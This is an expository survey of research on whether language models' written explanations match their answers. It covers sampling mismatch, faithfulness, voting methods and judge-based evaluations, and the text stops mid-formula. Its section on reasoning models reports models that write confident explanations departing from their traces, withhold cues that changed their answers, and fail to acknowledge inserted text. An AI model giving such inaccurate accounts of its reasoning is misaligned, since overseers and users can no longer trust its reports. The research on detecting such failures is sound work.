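# Consistency between explanations and answers in in-context learning with large language models

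## Explanations in in-context learning and what it means for them to match the answer

In-context learning is when a large language model performs a task using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with its correct label. Researchers often add a short free-text explanation of why the label is correct, and the model will then usually write its own explanation for the next input. Either people or language models can write the explanations in the demonstrations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by humans, by a separate language model, and by the model being tested.

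People ask a model for an explanation because it may make the answer more accurate and seems to show how the model reached it. Both reasons hold only if the explanation matches the answer, which is not guaranteed, since the model generates both as text, one after the other.

Much of the research on this uses natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The e-SNLI dataset contains such pairs along with explanations written by human annotators, so it is a convenient source of demonstrations.

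### The two orders

An invented prompt with a single demonstration, followed by the input the model has to label, looks like this when the explanation comes first:

```
Premise: A boy is asleep on a train.
Hypothesis: The boy is reading.
Explanation: A sleeping boy cannot be reading.
Label: contradiction

Premise: A woman is selling oranges at an outdoor market.
Hypothesis: The woman is indoors.
Explanation:
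```

The same prompt with the label first:

```
Premise: A boy is asleep on a train.
Hypothesis: The boy is reading.
Label: contradiction
Explanation: A sleeping boy cannot be reading.

Premise: A woman is selling oranges at an outdoor market.
Hypothesis: The woman is indoors.
Label:
```

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call these arrangements explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. Their e-SNLI prompts contained 32 demonstrations and joined the two parts with "because", either before the explanation or at the start of the sentence. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, is a form of explain-then-predict.

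The order in which the model writes the explanation and the label determines which can influence the other. In explain-then-predict, the model computes the label from text that already includes its explanation, so the explanation can change the label. In predict-then-explain, the model writes the label first, so its explanation for that input cannot affect the label. The explanations in the demonstrations still can, as Ye and Durrett point out, because they are in the prompt either way. Even when the model writes its explanation first, the label may not depend on it, and an explanation written afterwards may happen to describe accurately how the model reached the label.

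### Four relations between explanation and answer

Suppose the model correctly answers "contradiction" for the orange seller and explains, "An outdoor market is not indoors." Papers have used "consistency" for several comparisons, and whether this explanation matches the answer depends on which one is meant.

**Entailment consistency** holds when a human reader who accepts the explanation would conclude the answer the model gave, which is how Ye and Durrett define consistency. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) turned this definition into a procedure for longer reasoning. They removed the final answer from the end of the model's text and gave the rest, with the question, to an evaluator, who picked one of the original answer options or marked the case "inconclusive". The reasoning does not support the answer if the evaluator picks a different option or marks the case inconclusive.

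This is a separate matter from correctness, which compares the answer with the true label and ignores the explanation. Ovalle and colleagues cross the two properties, and all four combinations are possible for the orange seller:

| Explanation | Label given | Correct? | Supported by the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outdoor market is not indoors. | contradiction | yes | yes |
| There is no information about where the woman is. | contradiction | yes | no |
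| There is no information about where the woman is. | neutral | no | yes |
| An outdoor market is not indoors. | neutral | no | no |

An explanation is factual if its statements are true to the input text, which is separate from whether it implies the label. For example, suppose a model gives the explanation "The woman is standing in a car park, and a car park is outdoors" with the label "contradiction". The label is correct and the explanation implies it, but the premise doesn't mention a car park. This response would still count as a success on both accuracy and entailment consistency. Conversely, the last row of the table has a factual explanation that rules out its label. Factuality is also harder to judge on some tasks than on others. Ye and Durrett did not score it on e-SNLI because explanations there often draw on common knowledge that the two sentences neither confirm nor refute.

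**Sampling mismatch** involves no reader. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and users often have it draw the next word at random from those probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how much the draw favours the likeliest word. At temperature zero (greedy decoding) the model always takes the likeliest one. Say that after writing "An outdoor market is not indoors" the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.70, "neutral" 0.25 and "entailment" 0.05. In a quarter of draws the label will then be "neutral", although the model's own probabilities, given its own explanation, favour "contradiction". If $\mathcal{P}$ is the prompt, $x$ the input, $e_j$ the explanation in the $j$-th sampled response and $y_j$ the label that follows it, there is a sampling mismatch when

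$$y_j \neq \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid \mathcal{P}, x, e_j).$$

In *Explanation-Aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-Context Learning*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023) named temperature sampling as a source of disagreement between explanations and labels, and built a voting method partly to counter it.

This is different from entailment consistency. Suppose that, after the same sensible explanation, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "neutral". If it draws "neutral", there is no sampling mismatch, but the explanation doesn't support the answer. The explanation does support "contradiction", but drawing that answer would be a sampling mismatch because the model gave "neutral" a higher probability. Ye and Durrett used greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, and still found explanations that did not imply their answers, so sampling can explain only part of the problem.

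An explanation is **faithful** if it correctly describes what made the model give its answer. Suppose that every demonstration in the prompt happens to have the label "contradiction", and that the model has picked up this pattern and would give the same label to almost any input. It still writes "An outdoor market is not indoors." This explanation is true to the premise and implies the correct label, but it played no part in producing that label. A reader could not tell this from the text, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), argued that researchers should define and evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They also wanted faithfulness measured by degree, whereas much of the literature had treated it as a yes-or-no property.

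Conversely, an explanation can be faithful without justifying the answer. A model might choose "contradiction" because it associates that label with hypotheses that share few words with the premise. If it then wrote "The hypothesis shares few words with the premise", the explanation would be faithful, but it would give a reader no reason to prefer "contradiction" to "neutral".

Since the causes lie inside the model, researchers mostly test faithfulness from outside, by altering the input or the explanation and checking whether the answer changes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests measure only whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another. They consider this consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce the answer and the explanation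 through different internal processes and still look coherent. The objection seems right, but it doesn't settle how much weight a failed test deserves. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the metrics they used could disagree substantially about which explanations were faithful.

**Cross-example consistency** means that the model's answers to related inputs agree with what its explanation implies about them. Suppose the model explains its answer about the orange seller with the broader claim "Markets are outdoors." This implies the label "contradiction", so entailment consistency holds. Suppose the model then receives the premise "A man is selling fish in a covered market hall" and the hypothesis "The man is outdoors". A reader who believed the explanation would expect "entailment", but the model answers "contradiction". Both of the model's answers are correct, but its explanation still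 misled the reader about how it behaves. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same failure with a model that explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, and then denies that penguins fly.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formalizes this. A person sees an input $x$, the model's output and its explanation $e_x$, and from these forms a mental model $h_{e_x}$, a function that maps a new input $x'$ to the output the person expects. If the explanation gives no basis for a guess, $h_{e_x}(x') = \bot$, and that input is excluded. Precision is the share of the remaining inputs on which the expected output matches the model's actual output. For example, "An outdoor market is not indoors" supports no prediction about the fish seller, so the covered hall does not lower its precision,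 whereas "Markets are outdoors" supports a prediction, which is wrong. An explanation could therefore score well by implying very little, so the paper also measures generality.

Researchers differ on how close consistency across examples comes to faithfulness. Chen and colleagues list the two as independent properties. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that the ability to predict a model from its explanation is a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language-model judge as the predictor. It seems safer to keep them separate, because an explanation can lead to correct predictions without describing how the model reached its answers. For example, if a model reacts only to the word "outdoor", its answers would match the explanation "An outdoor market is not indoors" on many market scenes. A person relying on that explanation would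 predict those answers correctly, but for a reason the model did not use.

### Voting over sampled explanations

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a method that relies on explanations without inspecting them. One prompts the model in the explain-then-predict order, samples several responses at a temperature above zero, and returns the label that occurs most often:

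$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_j = y)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled responses, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(y_j = y)$ equals 1 if the $j$-th response ends in label $y$ and 0 otherwise. If ten responses about the orange seller contain seven labels "contradiction", two "neutral" and one "entailment", the result is "contradiction". The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers from a fixed set because it counts how often each answer occurs. It also discards the explanations, since the formula does not include $e_j$.

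A mismatch between explanation and answer matters for voting because a response that ends in "neutral" adds a full vote for "neutral" even if its explanation points to "contradiction". It also matters for interpretability because someone who reads the explanation to learn why the model gave its answer may end up with reasons that support a different answer or that didn't affect the model's answer.

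The name "self-consistency" often causes confusion. Parcalabescu and Frank use it for agreement between a model's explanation and its behaviour, so "self-consistency voting" is a clearer name for the method that counts votes. "Consistency" alone has further meanings. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, measured how often different models reach the same answer when given the same explanation. On a benchmark of medical calculations, shared explanations raised agreement from 25% to 66%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers. This is evidence that an explanation can influence the answer of any model given it, but not that it describes what caused the original model's answer.

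### What changes with reasoning models

In the 2022 experiments, a model such as GPT-3 typically wrote a label and a sentence or two of explanation, so there was only one explanation to compare with one answer. Current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, produce more text and more kinds of it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual format as a reasoning trace between special markers, followed by the final answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, divide the response into the steps of the trace, the conclusion reached inside the trace, a user-facing explanation after the trace, and the final answer.

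For the orange seller, the trace might discuss the word "outdoor" and end with "contradiction", the user-facing explanation might present a tidy argument, and the final answer might be "neutral". Yang and colleagues call a difference between the trace's conclusion and the final answer self-disagreement. Among responses that had already proved inconsistent in other tests, it made up more than 30% of cases for the smallest models they tried, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B. They use the term post-hoc rationalisation when the trace and final answer agree but the user-facing explanation departs from the trace, for example when the trace contains an admitted guess and the explanation is confident. They also look for withholding, where a cue in the prompt changed the answer but neither the trace nor the explanation mentions it.

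Reasoning traces make the distinction between explaining before and after answering less clear. A user-facing explanation comes before the final answer, as in explain-then-predict, but after the trace has already reached a conclusion. A user can also ask for a further explanation after the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into the trace changed the models' outputs, but the models mostly did not acknowledge the inserted text when asked to explain the change. An unfaithful follow-up explanation therefore does not prove that the trace had no effect on the output.

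Outside researchers may not see the trace the model wrote. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that some providers show a summarised paraphrase of a hidden trace. If such a summary fails to support the answer, the fault may lie in the summary rather than in the trace.

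## How one model can produce an explanation and an answer that disagree

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes the probability of each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. For an input $x$, an explanation $e$ and a label $y$, the explain-then-predict order gives

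$$p(e, y \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e)$$

and the predict-then-explain order gives

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, y).$$

The demonstrations affect every term, but the notation omits them. One can factor any joint distribution in either order. But the two orders use different prompts, so the model may assign different joint probabilities to the same explanation and label. Each equation shows what the model computes in that order.

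### Why the explanation need not imply the label

Write $r(e)$ for the label that a reader who accepts the explanation would conclude. In explain-then-predict, the share of responses with entailment consistency is

$$\sum_e p(e \mid x)\; p(r(e) \mid x, e).$$

This probability equals 1 only if the model gives zero probability to every other label after every explanation it could write. The factorisation does not require that, and a model cannot meet the condition exactly, because the softmax function, which turns its internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero.

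The gap can be large. Suppose that for the orange seller at the outdoor market the model writes "An outdoor market is not indoors" half of the time and "There is no information about where the woman is" the other half. After either explanation it gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 and "neutral" 0.2. Multiplying the two factors gives the probability of each response:

| Explanation | "contradiction" | "neutral" |
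|---|---|---|
| An outdoor market is not indoors. | 40% | 10% |
| There is no information about where the woman is. | 40% | 10% |

The label is correct 80% of the time, but in half of the responses the explanation doesn't support it. In 40% of responses, the explanation is that there is no information, but the label is "contradiction". In another 10%, the explanation is that the woman is outdoors, but the label is "neutral".

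In this example $p(y \mid x, e) = p(y \mid x)$, so the label depends on the input alone. This is possible because the premise and hypothesis are still in the context when the model computes the label. Real models can fall anywhere between this case and one in which the label always follows the explanation. Demonstrations whose explanations support their labels make supported labels more probable, but they only give the model a pattern to continue and do not require the label to follow from the explanation. Training that rewards only the final answer does not require this either. Removing the randomness does not ensure agreement, because at temperature zero the model in the example would answer "contradiction" after both explanations. This is how Ye and Durrett could find unsupported answers under greedy decoding.

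In predict-then-explain, the model has already fixed the label when it starts the explanation. If it writes "neutral" for the orange seller, "There is no information about where the woman is" becomes a likely continuation, because the demonstrations pair that label with sentences about missing information. The response then has entailment consistency. A high rate of agreement when the label comes first may therefore show only that the model is good at fitting explanations to labels.

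The model can also base its explanation on the input rather than the label it gave. For example, it might write "neutral" and then "An outdoor market is not indoors." Yu and colleagues planned to collect bad explanations by taking those that accompanied wrong labels, but with predict-then-explain, the model sometimes gave a wrong label followed by a reasonable explanation.

### Drawing the label at random

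Sampling adds another source of disagreement. At temperature $T$ the model draws a label in proportion to $p(y \mid x, e)^{1/T}$, so the probability of drawing $y$ is

$$q_T(y \mid x, e) = \frac{p(y \mid x, e)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, e)^{1/T}}.$$

The formula assumes that the label is a single token, such as "Yes" or an option letter. If the label is longer, the model applies the temperature at each token, which can give a somewhat different result.

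The probability of a sampling mismatch after explanation $e$ is therefore

$$1 - \max_y q_T(y \mid x, e).$$

At $T = 1$ the model draws from its original probabilities. With the label probabilities from the earlier orange-seller example (0.70, 0.25 and 0.05), the mismatch rate is 30% at $T = 1$, about 20% at $T = 0.7$ and about 12% at $T = 0.5$.

Lowering the temperature reduces mismatches least when the leading labels have similar probabilities. With two labels at 0.55 and 0.45, the mismatch rate is 45% at $T = 1$ and still 43% at $T = 0.7$. This matters for voting because a few changed labels can decide the result when the probabilities are close.

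### Counting labels and adding probabilities

Self-consistency voting counts the labels the model happened to draw. Suppose it has written $N$ explanations, and hold them fixed. The $j$-th response then contributes a vote for $y$ with probability $q_T(y \mid x, e_j)$, and the expected share of votes for $y$ is the average of those probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_j = y) \,\middle|\, e_1, \dots, e_N\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_T(y \mid x, e_j).$$

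One can compute the right-hand side without drawing any labels. Yu and colleagues proposed doing almost this under the name soft probability aggregation. Their method samples the explanations as before, adds up the probabilities of each label, and returns the label with the largest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, e_j).$$

The formula uses the original probabilities $p$, so it matches the expected vote exactly only at $T = 1$. At the sampling temperature of 0.7, its totals differ slightly.

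The benefit shows up in the variance. If the responses are independent, the variance of a label's vote share is

$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}[q_T(y \mid x, e)] + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[q_T(y \mid x, e)\,(1 - q_T(y \mid x, e))\big].$$

The term with $\operatorname{Var}$ reflects how much the label's probability changes from one explanation to another, and the term with $\mathbb{E}$ is the noise from drawing labels. Adding probabilities at the same temperature removes this noise but leaves the variation between explanations, which only more samples can reduce.

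A small example shows how the methods can differ. There are two possible labels, A and B, and the model has written three explanations:

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Most probable label | Mismatch rate at $T = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A | 43% |
| Explanation 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A | 43% |
| Explanation 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | B | 4% |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.80 | A, by 2 to 1 | |

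If each explanation counts as one vote for its most probable label, A wins 2 to 1. If the probabilities are summed instead, B wins 1.80 to 1.20. Under plain voting at $T = 0.7$, A wins about 35% of the time and B about 65% when labels are drawn repeatedly after the same three explanations. A's expected vote share is 39%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points that comes entirely from drawing the labels.

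So correcting each drawn label to the most probable one changes what the vote measures rather than just removing noise, because a preference of 0.55 now counts as much as one of 0.90. Whether B is the better answer depends on whether the 0.90 should count for more. It should if the model's label probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that labels with a probability of 0.90 are correct about 90% of the time. But if the model confidently followed a mistake in the third explanation, summing the probabilities will give that mistake more influence than counting the labels would.

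The difference does not disappear with more samples. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe voting as a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's distribution over answers, meaning an estimate from random samples. Plain voting and summing at the same temperature both approach that distribution, but summing does so with less noise. Voting by most probable label instead approaches the share of explanations after which each label is most probable. If the three explanations in the table were equally likely and the only ones possible, A's share would approach two thirds under that rule and about 40% under the others.

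Temperature also affects which explanations the model writes, and so changes the distribution that the vote estimates. On two mathematics benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that once the model had produced enough samples for the vote to settle, accuracy rose with temperature and often peaked near 1.0. With few samples, lower temperatures gave higher accuracy. Lowering the temperature to avoid mismatches may therefore also remove useful variety among the explanations.

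### Mismatch rates in PaLM 2 and FLAN-UL2

Yu and colleagues measured the rate of sampling mismatch in two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (S and the larger L) and in FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They sampled nine explanations per input from e-SNLI, OpenbookQA (multiple-choice science questions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer). The mismatch rate was between 10.00% and 14.60%. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each way of combining the samples, without the explanation scorer, which is the other half of their method.

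| Dataset and model | Mismatch rate | Plain voting | Most probable labels | Summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, PaLM 2-S | 14.60% | 68.68 | 73.20 | 73.84 |
| e-SNLI, PaLM 2-L | 10.06% | 87.34 | 87.90 | 88.94 |
| OpenbookQA, PaLM 2-S | 13.96% | 83.47 | 83.68 | 83.91 |
| OpenbookQA, PaLM 2-L | 10.71% | 92.88 | 93.51 | 93.72 |
| StrategyQA, FLAN-UL2 | 10.00% | 76.01 | 78.42 | 77.31 |

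On e-SNLI with PaLM 2-S, summing raised accuracy by 5.16 points, and 4.52 of those points came from replacing the drawn label with the most probable one. More samples also reduce the noise. When Yu and colleagues gave plain voting enough extra samples to match the compute used by their complete method, its accuracy in this setting rose to 71.94%.

This was by far the largest gain. Yu and colleagues suggest that summing helps more where mismatches are more common, but the table only weakly supports this. PaLM 2-S had nearly the same mismatch rate on OpenbookQA but gained only 0.44 points. A mismatch changes the result only if the vote is close, so the mismatch rate alone is unlikely to predict the gain.

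Two of the entries for summed probabilities in the table above conflict with figures elsewhere in the paper. The table uses the main results, but the paper's comparison of aggregation methods lists 88.21 for PaLM 2-L on e-SNLI and 78.70 for FLAN-UL2. In the main results, 88.21 belongs to a variant that uses the explanation scorer without summing, and 78.70 belongs to the complete method. The errors appear in both the 2023 preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in 2024. For FLAN-UL2, summing did worse than most-probable-label voting if the main results figure is used, but better in the paper's comparison. The figures in the other three rows are the same throughout the paper.

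An example from e-SNLI shows the effect of the two corrections. The premise describes a Seattle firefighter in front of his truck, the hypothesis describes the man in front of an ambulance, and the correct label is "contradiction". Of PaLM 2-S's nine responses, four were labeled "neutral", three "entailment" and two "contradiction", so plain voting chose the wrong label. One of the "neutral" labels followed the explanation "Ambulances are not fire trucks", although the model assigned "contradiction" a probability of 0.614 and "neutral" only 0.372. Correcting that mismatch leaves a three-way tie. Adding each label's probabilities across the nine responses gives 4.07 for "contradiction", 2.70 for "neutral" and 2.11 for "entailment", because "contradiction" was a close second after several other explanations.

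Yu and colleagues also asked people whether explanations implied the predictions in 80 instances from each of two datasets. The raters found fewer disagreements between explanations and predictions after summing, which suggests that random draws caused some of these models' failures of entailment consistency.

### What adding probabilities cannot correct

Summing uses the probabilities the model assigns after each explanation, even if they don't fit what the explanation means. In another example from Yu and colleagues, the question is whether every citizen of Samoa could send a letter to a unique employee of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Eight of the nine sampled explanations put Samoa's population below the bank's number of employees, which implies "True". After three of those eight, the model still gave "False" the higher probability. One of these three explanations compares about 195,000 people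 with 260,000 employees, and after it the model assigned 0.614 to "False" and 0.373 to "True".

In that response the model sampled "True", which was not its most probable label (a sampling mismatch) but was the one the explanation supports. Replacing it with the most probable label would have made the response less consistent for a reader. The total over all nine explanations still favoured the correct answer, "True", by 4.77 to 4.14, whereas plain voting had chosen "False" by six to three. But Yu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the method's success, and the sum would have favoured the wrong answer if the model had misjudged a few more of its explanations.

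Reducing noise also helps only when the right label has the highest average probability. Otherwise it makes a wrong result more likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9%, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

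The sum requires a fixed set of labels, so Yu and colleagues did not apply it to arithmetic problems with numerical answers. It also requires label probabilities, and they considered the method hard to use with services such as ChatGPT that did not return them. The service Bahuguna used returned probabilities for only the five most probable tokens at each position, which did not always include every option letter.

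When a service doesn't provide probabilities, Yu and colleagues suggest sampling labels repeatedly and using their frequencies instead. If the service lets the user supply an explanation for the model to continue from, a partial remedy requires fewer samples. The user can sample explanations at a normal temperature and then request each label at temperature zero. This yields the most probable label for each explanation, and on e-SNLI with PaLM 2-S that correction accounted for most of the gain.

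### Sampling mismatch after longer explanations

The explanations in these worked cases were mostly a sentence or two long, and they often left more than one label likely. A longer explanation usually reaches a conclusion before the model writes the label, so random sampling may have little effect on which label it writes.

Bahuguna measured this on the GPQA questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, using 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. The measure was the margin at the answer, which is the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote minus that of the most probable other letter. A margin of $m$ nats means odds of $e^m$ to 1. Among samples whose answer differed from the most common answer to the same question, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% of these samples had a margin above 10 nats, or odds of about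 22,000 to one. Bahuguna set the thresholds for both results in advance (15 nats and 60%) and tested them once, on 69 questions not used in the earlier analysis.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites the median as 20.52 nats. That figure comes from an earlier version of Bahuguna's paper, which left out 19 samples for which the returned probabilities gave only a bound on the margin.

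The margins were large, so most of these disagreements did not come from the final draw. The model had written different explanations and strongly preferred a different letter after each one. Bahuguna does not report how often the model drew a letter other than the most probable one, but the other figures limit the rate of such mismatches. A margin above 10 nats rules out a mismatch, and about 78% of all samples with a measured margin exceeded 10 nats. For the mismatch rate to reach even 10%, nearly half of the remaining samples would have to be mismatches, which would require near-ties in most of them. The rate is probably well below the one Yu and colleagues found.

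In the same experiment, responses averaged 602 tokens. The average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) was about 0.24 nats per token outside the answer and about 0.05 nats at the answer, which gives a total of roughly 140 nats for the explanation and 0.05 for the label. Almost all of the randomness is therefore in $p(e \mid x)$ and very little is in $p(y \mid x, e)$, although much of the variation in the explanation is only in wording. When the label probabilities after each explanation are close to 0 or 1, adding them across explanations gives nearly the same result as counting labels.

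The remaining differences in confidence were also of little use. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had margins above 10 nats, so confidence carried some information about which questions the model could answer. But summing is used to choose between answers to the same question, and within questions Bahuguna detected no such difference between correct and incorrect samples (the average was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to +2.2). The study covers one small model and did not test an aggregation rule based on the margin.

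It also provides no direct evidence about reasoning models. Bahuguna tried three, but one was unavailable from the provider and the other two too often reached their token limit before answering. Althoubi had more success with open Qwen3 models, whose reasoning trace can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of 280 combinations of model, benchmark and confidence-weighting method beat plain voting after correction for multiple tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. These results make a large gain from soft probability aggregation seem unlikely, but they do not test that method. The methods tested weight each sampled label by a confidence score instead of spreading its vote over all the labels, and some of the scores were unrelated to label probability.

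One of Althoubi's findings gives a reason to be wary of label probabilities after a reasoning trace. In a linear model that combined six confidence signals, the probability of the answer tokens had a positive weight for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off (+0.129) and a negative weight with reasoning on (−0.176). So with reasoning on, higher confidence in the final answer went with a greater chance of error when the other five signals were held fixed. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be, because a weight in a combined model can change sign when the signals overlap.

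Sampling mismatch therefore probably matters most when a model writes a short explanation and then a label, as in the experiments of 2022 and 2023. Neither Bahuguna nor Althoubi tested that format, and the mismatch rate for it in current models is unknown.

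## Studies that check whether the explanation implies the answer

The most direct way to measure entailment consistency is to read each explanation and decide which answer it supports. This requires only the text of the response, so researchers can do it for any model and on existing transcripts. The judgment can come from a set of rules, a person or a second language model.

### Rules and human readers on GPT-3 models

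Ye and Durrett measured consistency and factuality in four models available in 2022: OPT-175B, the original GPT-3, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and text-davinci-002. They used 250 test items from each of three datasets.

The first dataset was generated from templates so that rules could check the explanations. Here is a puzzle of the same form: "Anna calls Ben. Clara calls David. Emma helps Felix. George helps Henry. Ben and Felix are nurses. David and Henry are pilots. Who helps a nurse?" The answer is Emma, and the explanation is "Felix is a nurse and Emma helps Felix." Two people help someone and two people are nurses, so the model has to combine two facts to find the answer.

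An explanation counts as consistent if it uses the verb and profession from the question, links its two halves through the same person, and has the answer as the person who acts. It counts as factual if both halves appear word for word in the puzzle. A response can therefore pass one check and fail the other:

- "Ben is a nurse and Anna calls Ben", with the answer Anna, is factual but inconsistent, because the question asks who helps a nurse.
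- "Henry is a nurse and George helps Henry", with the answer George, is consistent but not factual, because Henry is a pilot.

The other two datasets were e-SNLI and an adversarial version of HotpotQA, in which the model must combine facts from two paragraphs presented alongside two misleading ones. Ye and Durrett read InstructGPT's responses to these datasets themselves. On 100 HotpotQA responses that both annotated, they agreed closely about factuality (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They report no kappa for consistency.

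The table shows their results for InstructGPT, in percent. The last two columns give the share of responses that had both the property and a correct answer, or neither.

| Dataset and order | Correct | Consistent | Factual | Factuality matches correctness | Consistency matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, explain-then-predict | 58.4 | 64.8 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Synthetic, predict-then-explain | 54.8 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 89.6 | 57.2 |
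| HotpotQA, explain-then-predict | 62.0 | 91.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| HotpotQA, predict-then-explain | 54.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 77.6 | 67.2 |
| e-SNLI, predict-then-explain | 62.0 | 98.8 | – | – | 62.0 |

Ye and Durrett left out explain-then-predict on e-SNLI because it made the model much less accurate there. Each row comes from a single set of demonstrations, so the rates might differ with another set. The HotpotQA questions are harder than usual because they chose half of them from questions the model had answered wrongly without explanations.

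InstructGPT gave an explanation inconsistent with its answer to one HotpotQA question. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, it wrote that Atzerodt was born on June 12, 1835 and Johnson on December 29, 1808, and then answered "George Atzerodt". Both dates match the paragraphs it was given, and they imply that Johnson was older. The response doesn't show whether the model compared the dates wrongly or never compared them.

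Ye and Durrett used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain this error or the inconsistency in 35.2% of explain-then-predict responses on the synthetic set.

A consistent explanation was also weak evidence that the answer was correct. Calculated from the percentages, 238 of the 250 predict-then-explain explanations on the synthetic set were consistent, but 104 of those accompanied a wrong answer. Factuality was far more informative in the same setting. Of the 129 factual explanations, 120 accompanied a correct answer, compared with 17 of the 121 that were not factual. When InstructGPT gave the wrong name, it usually invented a fact that would make that name correct. In explain-then-predict on the same puzzles, however, factuality was a slightly worse guide than consistency. Ye and Durrett then used approximate factuality scores to correct the model's predictions.

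A high consistency rate does not by itself show that a model's explanations are factual or its answers accurate. Ye and Durrett reversed the two halves of the explanations in the demonstrations, so that they read, for example, "Emma helps Felix and Felix is a nurse." InstructGPT's consistency in explain-then-predict rose from 64.8% to 97.6%, but the factuality of its explanations fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, and its answers became less accurate.

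The structure of the puzzles suggests that this happens because the wording affects whether a bad first choice leads to an inconsistency or a false statement. In the original wording, the model first picks a nurse. If it picks Ben, the true continuation is "Anna calls Ben", which has the wrong verb and makes the explanation inconsistent. In the reversed wording, the model first picks someone who helps. If it picks George, it can still write "Henry is a nurse", which is false but fits the question.

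All four models were more consistent on the synthetic puzzles when the label came first. Text-davinci-002, the strongest of them, was consistent 96.4% of the time with the label first and 85.2% with the explanation first. On HotpotQA, InstructGPT was more consistent with the explanation first, so neither order is more consistent in general.

### Language models as judges

Human annotation is slow, and rules work only when explanations follow a template, so researchers now often use a language model to check whether an explanation supports the answer. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller COT-T5-XL, to explain and then label social media posts that might contain hate speech. They gave each explanation and its label to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which classified the explanation as supporting the label, contradicting it or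 doing neither. Across three labelling tasks, it classified 96.4% to 99.6% of explanations as supporting the label and 0.4% to 3.6% as contradicting it.

These rates are for models trained on pairs of explanations and labels, so they may be higher than with prompting alone. The task was also easy for the judge. One sample explanation ends by calling the post "an example of implicit hate", and the label that follows is "Implicit Hate", so the judge could match them just by comparing the words. Nghiem and colleagues partly addressed this by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the explanations that passed also fitted the official definition of the label, and between 96.0% and 99.0% did. The judge did not see the post in either check, so its own opinion of the post could not affect the verdict, but it also could not tell whether the explanation described the post correctly.

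In the few contradictions, Llama's explanations often mentioned offensive sentiment in a post but then labelled the post "Normal", while COT-T5-XL's tended to assert a label at the start and reject it at the end. When the labels were more specific types of implicit hate, both models' explanations sometimes relied on the definition of a different label.

To validate the judge, one of the researchers independently labelled 150 random samples, and the agreement with GPT-4o-mini was a kappa of 0.92. Kappa is

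$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

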